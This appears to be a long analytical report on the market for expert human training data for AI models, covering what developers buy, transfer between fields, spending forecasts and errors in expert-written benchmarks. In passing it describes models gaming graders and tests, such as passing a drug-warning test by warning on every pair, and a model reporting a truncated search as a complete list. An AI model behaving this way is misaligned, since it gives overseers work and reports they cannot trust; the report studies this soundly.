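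This explains little of the total, however, because Mercor's largest customers can grade with their own models, which are among the strongest in the world. The terms matter to them only in fields where a rival's model is a much better judge. Rivalry is harder to dismiss, because it affects every developer and gets stronger as more money depends on having the best model. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a developer would gain nothing by matching its rivals' purchases or locking them out if expert data did nothing for a model.

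### What developers get for the money

News reports often describe the experts' work as grading. Hornstein and Weinberg of The Information, for example, write of lawyers, PhD holders and doctors who grade AI models' answers. Grading is supervision, but developers also buy many things they would need just as much if AI graders were perfect. The table shows what a developer could stop buying if it had a grader that judged every answer as well as the best expert in the field.

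| Purchase | Example | Still needed with a perfect AI grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | A doctor picks the better of two replies | No |
| Standards | A lawyer writes a rubric for a memo | No, since the grader would already know what makes a good memo |
| Problems | A chemist thinks of a question that the model gets wrong | Yes |
| Private facts | A former bank employee explains how the bank approves a loan | Yes |
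| Software | Engineers copy a hospital's record system | Yes |
| Tests | Accountants judge a finished model that they did not help train | Yes, to confirm that the training worked |

Much of what Mercor sells seems to be private facts. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody explains that AI developers' customers don't want to hand over data that would help automate much of their own business. The developers therefore hire former employees of such companies who know how the work gets done. A former employee who writes down the steps for approving a loan may not be exercising any judgment.

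Developers also buy facts without hiring experts. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of how someone used an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. It also reports that the founder of a profitable AI application asked a friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data, which came from users who weren't supervising anything.

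Building copies of software is mostly engineering work. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in. According to Zhidongxi, some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in some cases. If they are right, spending on environments could rise while the need for human judgment falls, yet spending on both appears in the same vendor's revenue.

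The more a developer relies on AI feedback, the more it may want human experts to test the result, because a model can learn to get high scores from its grader without doing the task well. Growing sales of tests could therefore mean that developers are using AI feedback more widely. Vendors also encourage testing. Scale's head of research explains in *Feeding the machine* that the company sells evaluations that show developers where their models are weak, and hopes they will then buy training data to fix the weaknesses.

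A defender of the argument could fairly reply that developers wouldn't need human tests if they fully trusted AI feedback. But paying for those tests shows only that developers are unwilling to rely on AI graders to evaluate themselves, whether or not the graders supervise well. A company may likewise hire outside auditors even when its accountants are excellent, because it can't confirm their work by asking them.

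The defender has a better reply about facts and standards. Paying a former bank employee to explain how the bank approves loans does show that an AI grader lacks that knowledge, but the gap closes once the explanation is written down and the grader can apply it. Buying problems from experts also shows a limit in models' ability to write hard questions, but a model that can't write a good chemistry problem may still grade the answers to one well.

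A single task often combines several of these purchases. On her first Mercor project, Katya, the former journalist in *You Could Be Next*, was one of several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. A bill for that project would show a single hourly rate covering the problem, the facts and the standard.

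According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the article on the site Ifeng (凤凰网), her next project was to judge whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. Lee and colleagues had found years earlier that AI feedback trained a model about as well as human feedback did on everyday helpfulness, which is a similar kind of judgment. The purchase alone doesn't show why the developer still paid for human ratings. It may have known of a weakness that the published experiments missed, wanted human ratings to check an AI grader against, or simply never tried a cheaper method.

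### Contractors who use chatbots

A developer that pays expert prices for human judgment may receive AI feedback instead. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. One contractor saw people using AI "all the time" and said it was the surest way to get fired. Another admitted using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor employed two of the three. A Mercor spokeswoman had already acknowledged, in comments Futurism relays from the Wall Street Journal, that the company caught some contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models.

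Nobody knows how common this is. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and one of Cox's sources said that "tons" had been caught among thousands, which is too vague to yield a percentage. The number caught is also a poor guide to the number doing it, because some uses of chatbots are hard to detect. The internal rules forbid reviewers to use AI detection software, which the document describes as unreliable. Reviewers instead watch for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell contractors what gave them away. This probably catches people who paste in a chatbot's answer, but not someone who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on its choice, because there is no prose to examine.

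Vendors try to stop contractors from using AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models on projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Contractors must also install time-tracking software. On OpenAI's projects, the ban also covers reviewers, who may not even use Grammarly or automatic translation when they write comments.

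How much harm undisclosed AI use does depends on the kind of mistakes it introduces. Suppose honest experts choose the better of two replies 80% of the time, and a share u of the contractors choose at random. The better reply then gets

0.8 × (1 − u) + 0.5 × u

of the votes. If a tenth of the contractors choose at random, that is 77%. However large u gets, the better reply keeps a majority as long as some contractors are honest. This is roughly the situation with one person Cox interviewed, who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to choosing at random or deliberately choosing the worst response. That contractor doubted that it made much difference, with hundreds of others rating the same prompts, and for the random choices this was probably right.

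Chatbots are more of a problem because their mistakes resemble one another. If the chatbot that contractors consult always prefers the worse reply on a certain kind of question, perhaps because that reply is longer, the better reply gets only 0.8 × (1 − u) of the votes. It loses its majority once u passes 37.5%, and the 2023 estimate for Mechanical Turk was as high as 46%. Expert projects have much closer supervision, so u is probably lower there, but a customer couldn't tell from the votes alone.

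Huxiu reports that some vendors also openly sell synthetic data, meaning data that a model wrote, with an expert's endorsement. The final judgment is still human if the expert checks every answer and corrects the bad ones, but if the expert endorses the data without checking it, the customer is paying extra for AI output.

Mercor uses models heavily. Foody wrote in November 2026 that the company spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries. Those salaries exclude the experts, who are contractors and receive two thirds of revenue, so the comparison doesn't show that models do most of the work behind Mercor's data. Unless Mercor is losing money, salaries and models together take at most a third of revenue, so models take at most 25%. Mercor would then pay its experts at least about $2.70 for every dollar it spends on running models. Foody adds that the models make Mercor's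 team better at their jobs, which suggests that many of them help with recruiting, checking and other internal work.

The ban on chatbots is some evidence for premise 4. If developers thought a chatbot's judgment was just as good, they could ask their own models directly for less than a cent, and vendors would have no human product to protect. But a customer might want the ban even if the quality were the same, to avoid paying $95 an hour for something available for less than a cent. A contractor who consults a rival's chatbot may also put output into the training data that the rival's terms forbid the developer to use.

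The premise that paid experts supply their own judgment is probably true of most expert work, though the exact share is unknown. Where it is false, developers may not notice. If a developer unknowingly trains on ratings from a chatbot and is satisfied with the model, it will order more, and its spending will look like further proof that AI can't supply the judgment.

### Software engineering

Spending on experts seems to be attracted to work that is easy to check. If it revealed gaps in AI feedback, it should be highest in fields where machines are worst at checking the work. The vendors interviewed for *Feeding the machine* named software engineering as their largest category, and code is among the easiest kinds of work to check by machine. Finance and consulting were the next largest categories. Law was popular too, but vendors found it harder to verify and so less suited to reinforcement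 learning. They said the most sought-after fields were both verifiable and economically valuable.

A machine can apply a test only after someone has written it. Suppose an engineer creates a task from a pharmacy's software, which fails to display a warning when a customer who takes lisinopril asks for ibuprofen. The model has to repair it. The engineer's first test enters both drugs and checks for the warning. A model could pass by making the software warn about every pair of drugs, so the engineer adds a second test, in which lisinopril and acetaminophen must produce no warning. The tests can then score thousands of attempts at almost no cost, without an engineer reading any of them. The developer has paid for a task and for tests that are valuable because a machine can apply them.

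Writing good tests is harder than the example suggests. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of automatically scored coding problems, and that an audit of 138 of the problems found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). A faulty automatic test gives the wrong reward every time, and it takes someone who understands the code to notice.

Developers also need problems that resemble real work. Training on self-contained puzzles produced models that could solve difficult coding challenges but did poorly on more ordinary engineering. Alex Ratner, the chief executive of Snorkel, told The Verge that models struggle most with work that seems much more mundane than a coding competition and has ambiguous measures of success. Developers hired engineers to supply such tasks. As an example of how much such problems can cost, Zhu and Kang estimate that people would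 charge $60,000 to produce the roughly 600 examples used in SkyRL-SQL, a project that taught a model to turn questions into database queries. That is 167 times the $360 the project used for computing. Almost none of the $60,000 would pay for grading, because a database query is easy to check by running it.

Some of the spending on software engineers probably does reveal a gap in AI feedback. Code can pass its tests and still be slow, ugly or impossible for anyone else to maintain, and AI developers may hire engineers to judge those qualities. But the sales figures would look the same if every engineer spent the day writing problems and tests, and the vendors themselves say demand favors work that a machine can verify. Spending can't show where the limits of AI feedback are, because software is at the top of the list despite being one of the best-automated fields.

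The size of the market for software also affects spending. A developer might pay for 10,000 coding tasks that improve its model only slightly, because many customers use the model for code. It might pay for none in a field where AI graders are very poor but few customers would buy the result. Woodworking may be such a field, although Ratner says Snorkel has had a request for that too.

### What the purchases do support

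The software case weakens the argument without reducing it to nothing. Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI feedback falls short in a particular field. If it does, they expect developers to buy more expert work there with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't, they still expect growing purchases with a probability of 70%, because developers would go on needing problems, facts, software and tests. When they learn that purchases have grown, the probability of a gap becomes

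0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

The numbers are invented, but growing purchases of expert work are weak evidence of a gap in AI feedback as long as they would be nearly as likely without one.

The spending does support a weaker conclusion, that AI developers expect at least some expert work to be worth more than it costs and more than an automated substitute. Companies with the world's strongest models, and Chinese companies with much smaller budgets, keep placing large orders and have begun to measure what they get for them, which makes this conclusion hard to deny. It implies that developers don't yet trust models to produce training data and tests entirely on their own. It doesn't establish whether the experts are supplying judgment or something else, and the developers' expectation could be wrong.

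Better purchasing data could support a stronger claim, especially bills that list judgments and standards separately from problems, facts, software and tests in each field. If developers bought fewer human judgments of everyday summaries, where AI feedback matches human feedback, but more human judgments of legal memos, that would suggest a gap in AI feedback on legal work. A rise only in purchases of legal problems would not suggest such a gap. The bills would also have to show which parts of each task a person did without a model's help.

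Even detailed bills can't show what would have happened with AI feedback, so a purchase is most convincing when it follows a direct test. If a developer compared training on radiologists' rubrics with training on its best model's rubrics, and then went back to the radiologists at full price, the order would be strong evidence of a gap. The evidence would be even stronger if the developer kept ordering as much after the vendor raised its rates, since a buyer with a good substitute would cut back.

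Zhu and Kang recommend that organizations tracking the inputs to AI development also track what developers spend on human data. A single total would make the market easier to measure, but it would combine spending on engineers who write coding problems with spending on doctors who judge medical advice. Developers that run ablations may already have much of the missing evidence. Kang suspects that developers are less keen to publicize their spending on data than on data centers, because a continuing need for human work fits poorly with what they tell investors about general-purpose AI.

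## Whether the need for experts shrinks as models improve

Even a perfect record of what developers buy would show only what they need now. Their future needs depend on generalization, meaning how much training a model on one task improves it at others. *Feeding the machine* gives the example of a model that has learned math and accounting. If the model generalizes well, it can also prepare a tax return. If it doesn't, someone has to pay accountants to write practice tasks on tax law, then on each state's rules, and again whenever the tax software changes.

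Daniel Kang, the University of Illinois computer scientist who compared labeling costs with computing costs, thinks events favor the second possibility. He told The Verge that if the AI companies were right, their need for human data would fall as their models improved, yet they are spending more than ever. Kang expects good human data in each field to become the main limit on AI progress. Companies would then buy data whenever they wanted to automate a task, and keep buying as the work changed. Brendan Foody of Mercor likewise says that reinforcement learning has "a limited generalization radius", so developers have to build tests for everything they want a model to do well. Foody sells those tests, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as AI developers do in the opposite one.

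### The argument from breadth

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why companies build environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser if models will soon learn such things on the job. Amodei replied that Anthropic trains on a wide range of tasks so that the model will also manage tasks it has never practiced, rather than trying to teach it every skill.

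Amodei argued mainly by analogy with the first stage of training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and was poor at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a crude form of linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from math contests to code and now to many other kinds of work. He said models already show "substantial generalization" from tasks with a mechanical check to tasks without one, but he gave no measurements. His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

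If Amodei is right, developers should still be buying a lot of expert data for now. GPT-2 got its breadth from text already on the internet, whereas someone has to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Amodei and Foody therefore both predict that developers will order more expert data, in more and more fields. Unlike Foody, Amodei expects models to eventually reach a point where they need little extra training for a new field.

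### Experiments on transfer between fields

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Kang worked on, tested the question directly. It compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of math, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in others. Training on either math or code improved scores on the other. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 points on math. But training on math, code or both left scores in the knowledge-heavy subjects almost unchanged. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports even less transfer. Training on math brought only marginal gains in code and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

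The averages in *Breaking Barriers* come from noisy results. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they were trained on, and six improved in others. One model scored 3.3% on a set of medical research questions before training on finance and 1.3% after. The only possible answers were yes, no and maybe, so guessing would score about a third. Scores that low probably reflect answers in the wrong format more than any loss of medical knowledge.

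Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on math, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at math but worse at those subjects. This result fits poorly with both Kang's view and Amodei's, since on either view data from a field should help at least in that field.

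Amodei could also reply that models trained on one or two subjects are like GPT-1, so he would expect them to generalize poorly. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models generalize better, but their largest had only 32 billion parameters.

More recent experiments used bigger models and tasks closer to office work. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a simulated online store for computer parts. The model played a customer support agent who looks up orders, checks whether parts fit together and decides on refunds. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, and an AI grader applied the rubrics. The researchers then tested the model on new tasks from the same store and on outside benchmarks.

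| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same store | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer service at a different retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| 108 long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The last test includes jobs such as managing servers and grading students' assignments, which have little to do with computer parts. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as fetching the right records first and applying a rule about dates consistently. They work for Surge AI, which sells such tasks, and they attribute the improvement to the quality of the expert work. But they did not train a second model on cheaper tasks for comparison, so any reasonable practice with tools may have had the same effect. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes similar transfer after training on a separate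 collection of about 2,000 agent tasks. Scores on the same outside test of retail customer service rose by 9.8 points, and scores in math, code and science held steady or rose slightly.

Transfer in these experiments seems to depend more on the steps of the work than on its subject. A model that practices searching one store's databases gets better at searching databases elsewhere, so developers may not need experts to teach it every piece of software. Neither of the two 2026 experiments tested professional judgment in medicine or law, where Kang and Foody's argument is stronger.

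### Forecasts of spending on data

OpenAI once expected its data costs to fall. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, the company forecast costs of $500 million "this year", declining to $200 million a year toward the end of the decade. "This year" was almost certainly 2024, because PC Gamer's other figures, including $44 billion of losses before a first profit in 2029, match those in Li's *OpenAI Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026*, from October 11, 2024. Both articles relay Weinberg's *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, which The Information published on October 9, 2024.

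According to the news site ForkLog, OpenAI later planned to increase its spending on experts and training environments from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030. That is growth of about 52% a year, whereas the earlier documents implied a decline of about 17% a year. By the end of the decade, the two forecasts differ 40-fold. Some of the difference may be because they count different things, since the 2024 cost of "acquiring training data" could include licenses for news archives and leave out training environments. Even so, OpenAI's expectations clearly changed a great deal in about a year.

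The $1 billion also makes it harder to believe the estimate in *Feeding the machine* that about five companies spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI outspends Anthropic and many other developers on data, so the other companies are unlikely to have spent the remaining $9 billion.

OpenAI's spending on data has grown at about the same rate as its spending on research computing. The $500 million was about 10% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. Barber and Denain put the research computing budget for 2026 at about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure, so the $1 billion planned for data in 2025 was again about 10%. At that ratio, spending $8 billion on data in 2030 would mean spending $80 billion on computing. OpenAI already plans to spend around $65 billion on training models in 2027, so data could well become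 a smaller share of its budget even if the higher forecast comes true.

### Why rising totals do not settle the dispute

The total amount of expert work is the product of two numbers:

total hours = types of task attempted × expert hours per type.

If the expert hours needed for each type of task halve every year while the number of types triples, total hours grow by 50% a year (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Someone who saw only the total might conclude that models were not generalizing at all.

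The number of types can't triple forever. One rough count of the types that exist comes from the US Department of Labor, which divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, such as drafting contracts or advising clients. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used an AI judge to match those tasks with the problems in 29 tests of AI agents, and counted a task as covered if at least five problems matched it. The tests cover 924 of the tasks, and 208 of the occupations have at least one covered task. The paper estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

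Coverage is very uneven. The tests cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

The map is a poor measure of what models can do. Mercor left out tests that the best models have already mastered and limited how many came from any one field, and developers have private tests and training tasks that outsiders can't count. Many of the uncovered tasks are also physical. Still, the map gives a rough sense of how much room is left, and its counts can be used to limit the tripling. In the table below, a developer starts with about 900 types of task, at an invented 1,000 expert hours each, and runs out of new types in the third year.

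| Year | Types of task | Hours per type | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 500 | 1,350,000 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 250 | 2,025,000 |
| 3 | 18,800 | 125 | 2,350,000 |
| 4 | 18,800 | 63 | 1,175,000 |
| 5 | 18,800 | 31 | 588,000 |

If expert work grew for three years and then fell below its starting level within two more, the vendors' sales during the first three years would look much as they have since 2024.

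The same map shows how much the total depends on the hours needed for each type of task. Writing five problems for each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks, at ten hours per problem, would take about 900,000 hours. Mercor's experts worked nearly three times that in the second quarter of 2026. Five problems per task might be enough for a model that generalizes well. If a model needed 500, the total would be 89 million hours, or about nine years of work at Mercor's recent pace.

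### What each view predicts

Total spending can't separate the two views for now, but they make different predictions about how developers spend the money.

| | If models generalize | If each field needs its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per new type of task | Fall quickly, because the model brings skills from other fields | Stay level, or rise as easy problems run out |
| Repeat purchases in the same field | Become rare | Continue as laws, software and working methods change |
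| Mix of fields | Moves on to new fields while orders in old ones shrink | Widens, with old fields still buying |

No developer publishes how many hours experts spend on each type of task, so the evidence is indirect. The clearest evidence concerns tasks that software or models can now produce without experts.

### Automated production of tasks

Automation is furthest along in coding tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to open-source software projects. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each project. A program then kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass without breaking anything that had worked before. This yielded 21,336 tasks. A related method, SWE-smith, creates more tasks by inserting bugs into working code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667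 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, buying that many would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

Models can also write the simulated software. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites AutoEnv, in which coding agents produce environments for about $4 each, compared with about $20,000 for a vendor's copy of a website. The $4 versions may be far simpler. One researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites and fill the market with useless environments.

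Rubrics have been slower to change, although Kourabi and Patel see a lot of promise in model-written ones and at least one startup makes them. Medical specialists in Japan accepted about four fifths of the criteria that GPT-5.5 adapted for them, so experts in some fields could already check drafts instead of doing much of the writing themselves.

Automating task production lowers the expert hours per task even if models don't generalize. A developer could generate 10,000 coding tasks by machine because its model needs every one of them. The fall in expert hours per task would then come from models having become good at writing tasks, and the developer would still need as much separate data in each field as before.

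### Problems that still catch models out

Better models can also make each problem take longer to write. Vendors often pay only for problems that a model fails. If the model solves a share s of the problems an expert comes up with, the expert has to write on average

1 / (1 − s)

problems to find one that it fails. That is two problems when the model solves half of them, ten when it solves 90%, and 50 when it solves 98%. ForkLog reports that student-level knowledge was enough at first, whereas AI companies now recruit people with experience at organizations such as NASA. The article expected top experts' rates to reach $150 to $250 an hour within eighteen months, and recruiters have since advertised $400 for some lawyers.

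Rising difficulty is therefore ambiguous evidence about whether the need for experts is shrinking. Experts spend more hours on each usable problem, which vendors can present as growing demand for expertise. But if an expert has to write 50 problems to find one that the model gets wrong, the model has nearly mastered that field.

Ordinary office work was still far from that point in early 2026. The best model that Mehta and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed only 30.8% of the tasks in the simulated store. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, using a search tool that returned at most ten results at a time. It got exactly ten, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the complete list. Most people who have worked in a store's back office would have checked for more. Current models would probably do better, but the example shows that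 spotting a model's mistake can depend more on familiarity with a job than on rare knowledge.

Developers also have more reason to pay for careful work on each task as the computing they spend on it grows. Mechanize cites an estimate that the transcripts of models' attempts get five times longer each year. At constant prices, the computing for a typical task would rise from $2,400 to $12,000 in a year. A developer might then pay twice as much for a task with fewer flaws, and the vendor's revenue would rise with no change in how well models generalize.

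### Repeat purchases and the mix of fields

Some purchases happen only once. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI can reuse the copies of websites it has bought to train later models. Tasks stop being useful sooner, because models master them. Replacing them with harder tasks in the same field fits Kang's view, unless the number of replacements falls each year.

Demand for math "might be shrinking", according to one of the people Barber and Denain interviewed, as the generalization view predicts for a subject that models have learned. But the founder of a company that builds environments gave a different reason, that math tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. Orders for routine business work, such as expense reports and customer records, are growing, and Kourabi and Patel also noticed more spending on photography, music and design. This wider mix fits both views, since Amodei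 wants breadth and Foody wants coverage.

Vendors' sales could also fall while developers use just as many experts. OpenAI is building its own team to manage human data, which lets it avoid the vendors' markup, and xAI has hired its own tutors since it started. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more" of this work themselves. A drop in Mercor's sales to OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI no longer needed experts to train its models.

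### The expected shift to business customers

Mercor expects the share of its revenue from foundation-model companies to fall from about 91% to under a third by 2030. It has told investors that AI startups and large corporations will together bring in more revenue than those companies by 2028, according to Zhidongxi. Its fundraising material already lists the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers.

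AI developers could buy as much as before, or more, even if this forecast is correct. Mercor expects a run rate of $2.8 billion at the end of 2026. If 91% of that still comes from foundation-model companies, they will be paying about $2.5 billion a year. If Mercor's total revenue reached about $7.6 billion in 2030, a third of it would equal that amount, and if the total were higher, AI developers could be spending more.

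Foody argues that businesses will need experts because models lack two kinds of knowledge: how a job is done and how a particular company does it. General models may well learn the first but not the second, which includes things like a bank's private lending rules. But the bank might not have to pay to train a model on those rules. Amodei says that models are already very good at learning from material in their prompt, up to about a million tokens at a time, so an employee could give the model the written rules. Foody's argument is therefore strongest for rules that nobody has written down.

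Business customers don't always need professionals. The mattress company Eight Sleep wanted its beds to detect snoring, but existing models struggled, so the data company Centaur AI enlisted more than 50,000 people to label snores. Centaur's founder, Erik Duhaime, whose company depends on demand from such customers, is confident that this demand will keep growing whatever happens to the largest models.

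Mercor's financial forecasts also imply that it will spend a smaller share of its sales on experts. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Its direct costs, which are mostly payments to experts, would therefore fall from about 67 cents of each dollar of sales to 44 cents. Mercor could achieve this by selling the same tasks to several customers, having models do more of the work, or paying experts less. Its total payments to experts would still grow if revenue rose by more than about half, and Mercor is promising its investors far more growth than that.

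## What paid experts can and cannot judge

Paid experts can supervise a model only as far as they can tell good work from bad, however much of their work AI developers buy. A crowdworker may be unable to judge whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril. A pharmacist can judge that and much harder questions, but pharmacists also make mistakes, disagree with one another and face questions they can't answer.

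### When physicians disagree

Along with HealthBench, OpenAI published 60,896 verdicts by individual physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses these verdicts to look for the causes of disagreement. Physicians who judged the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people doing so at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

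The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split over borderline ones. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so these outliers did not cause the disagreement. Medical specialty explained little of it either.

When a question left out context or used ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If a question about ibuprofen doesn't mention the patient's kidneys, one physician may mark an answer down for not including a question about them, while another may assume they are healthy. Vendors could prevent some of these disagreements by paying for fuller scenarios, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

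Disagreement limits how well any grader can appear to perform. If a share q of physicians would mark a criterion as met, two of them disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The best possible grader always sides with the majority, so it agrees with a randomly chosen physician with probability

max(q, 1 − q).

In HealthBench, two physicians disagree about 22% of the time on average. If physicians were equally likely to disagree on every case, the best possible grader would agree with individual physicians 87% of the time. If all the disagreement came from evenly split cases, it would agree only 78% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 80% of the time could therefore be close to the best possible or have a lot of room to improve.

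When a grader is tested on how often it agrees with physicians, one that is more accurate than the physicians can score lower than one that copies them. If most physicians share a mistaken belief about a drug, the test counts the more accurate grader's correct verdicts as errors. A grader trained on the physicians' verdicts would learn the same mistake, and hiring more physicians who share it would not help.

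### Errors in expert-written questions

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI collected 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many fields for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors had to show that leading models got each question wrong. Reviewers then assessed the questions, but did not have to verify an explanation fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

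FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. It used one of its agents, Crow, and independent experts to compare the official answers with published research. The literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of 3.7 percentage points, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), which quotes the audit. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about 50% of the answers and that about 20% depended on interpretation.

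One question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the American standard allows an hour for vials but requires immediate use of an ampule. AI research tools often gave the same wrong answer, so an AI check of the answer key could easily have approved it. FutureHouse suspected that a slide from a pharmacy board meeting had misled both the tools and the question's author.

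Phan and colleagues responded with their own review and revised their paper. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the benchmark. The 18% rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, which they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. They also argued that such disagreement is normal in difficult expert tests. Their reply explains much of the gap between the two results, but an answer that misreads a pharmacy standard is still wrong, even if experts often disagree on other questions.

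*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later check by researchers at Alibaba, covered all 2,500 questions and combined expert reviews with repeated attempts by several models. The researchers confirmed 668 questions as written, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Many repairs may have changed only the explanation, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. On questions where the repair changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Some of that rise may come from the method, because the researchers treated disagreement with the models as one sign that an answer needed another look.

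Choosing questions that models fail tends to concentrate errors. Suppose a share e of experts' answer keys are wrong and the model solves a share s of the sound questions. If the model never matches a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions it fails is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

If 5% of the original answer keys are wrong and a model solves half of the questions with correct keys, removing the questions it solves leaves a set in which 10% of the keys are wrong. That share rises to 21% when the model solves 80% of the questions with correct keys, and to 51% when it solves 95%. Data vendors often pay only for questions that a model fails, so their questions need more checking as models improve, even if their experts are as careful as ever.

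Models can help experts check their questions and answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians wrote questions for five models to attempt. Several mathematicians found errors in their own questions when they wrote out the solutions, and many revised a question, or sometimes its answer, after seeing the models' replies.

### Experts with AI assistance

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested this kind of help on code. They trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those rankings for reinforcement learning. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they could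 recognize a good critique even where they might not have found the bug themselves.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But the model reported far more nonexistent problems than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

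The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who saw its critique rated the answer substantially lower 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the first included only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the critic helped find errors in ratings OpenAI had paid people to give. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the assisted reviews produces a better coding model, because it would have cost too much.

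*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pairs did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI to begin with, but this becomes less common as models improve.

A developer can get around this by sending people only the cases where they are likely to do better. If the AI decides all the others, then

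combined accuracy = AI accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases).

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared an AI checker with human raters on 1,918 factual sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, however, people scored 71.3% and the checker 60.5%. Sending people those sentences, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over the checker alone.

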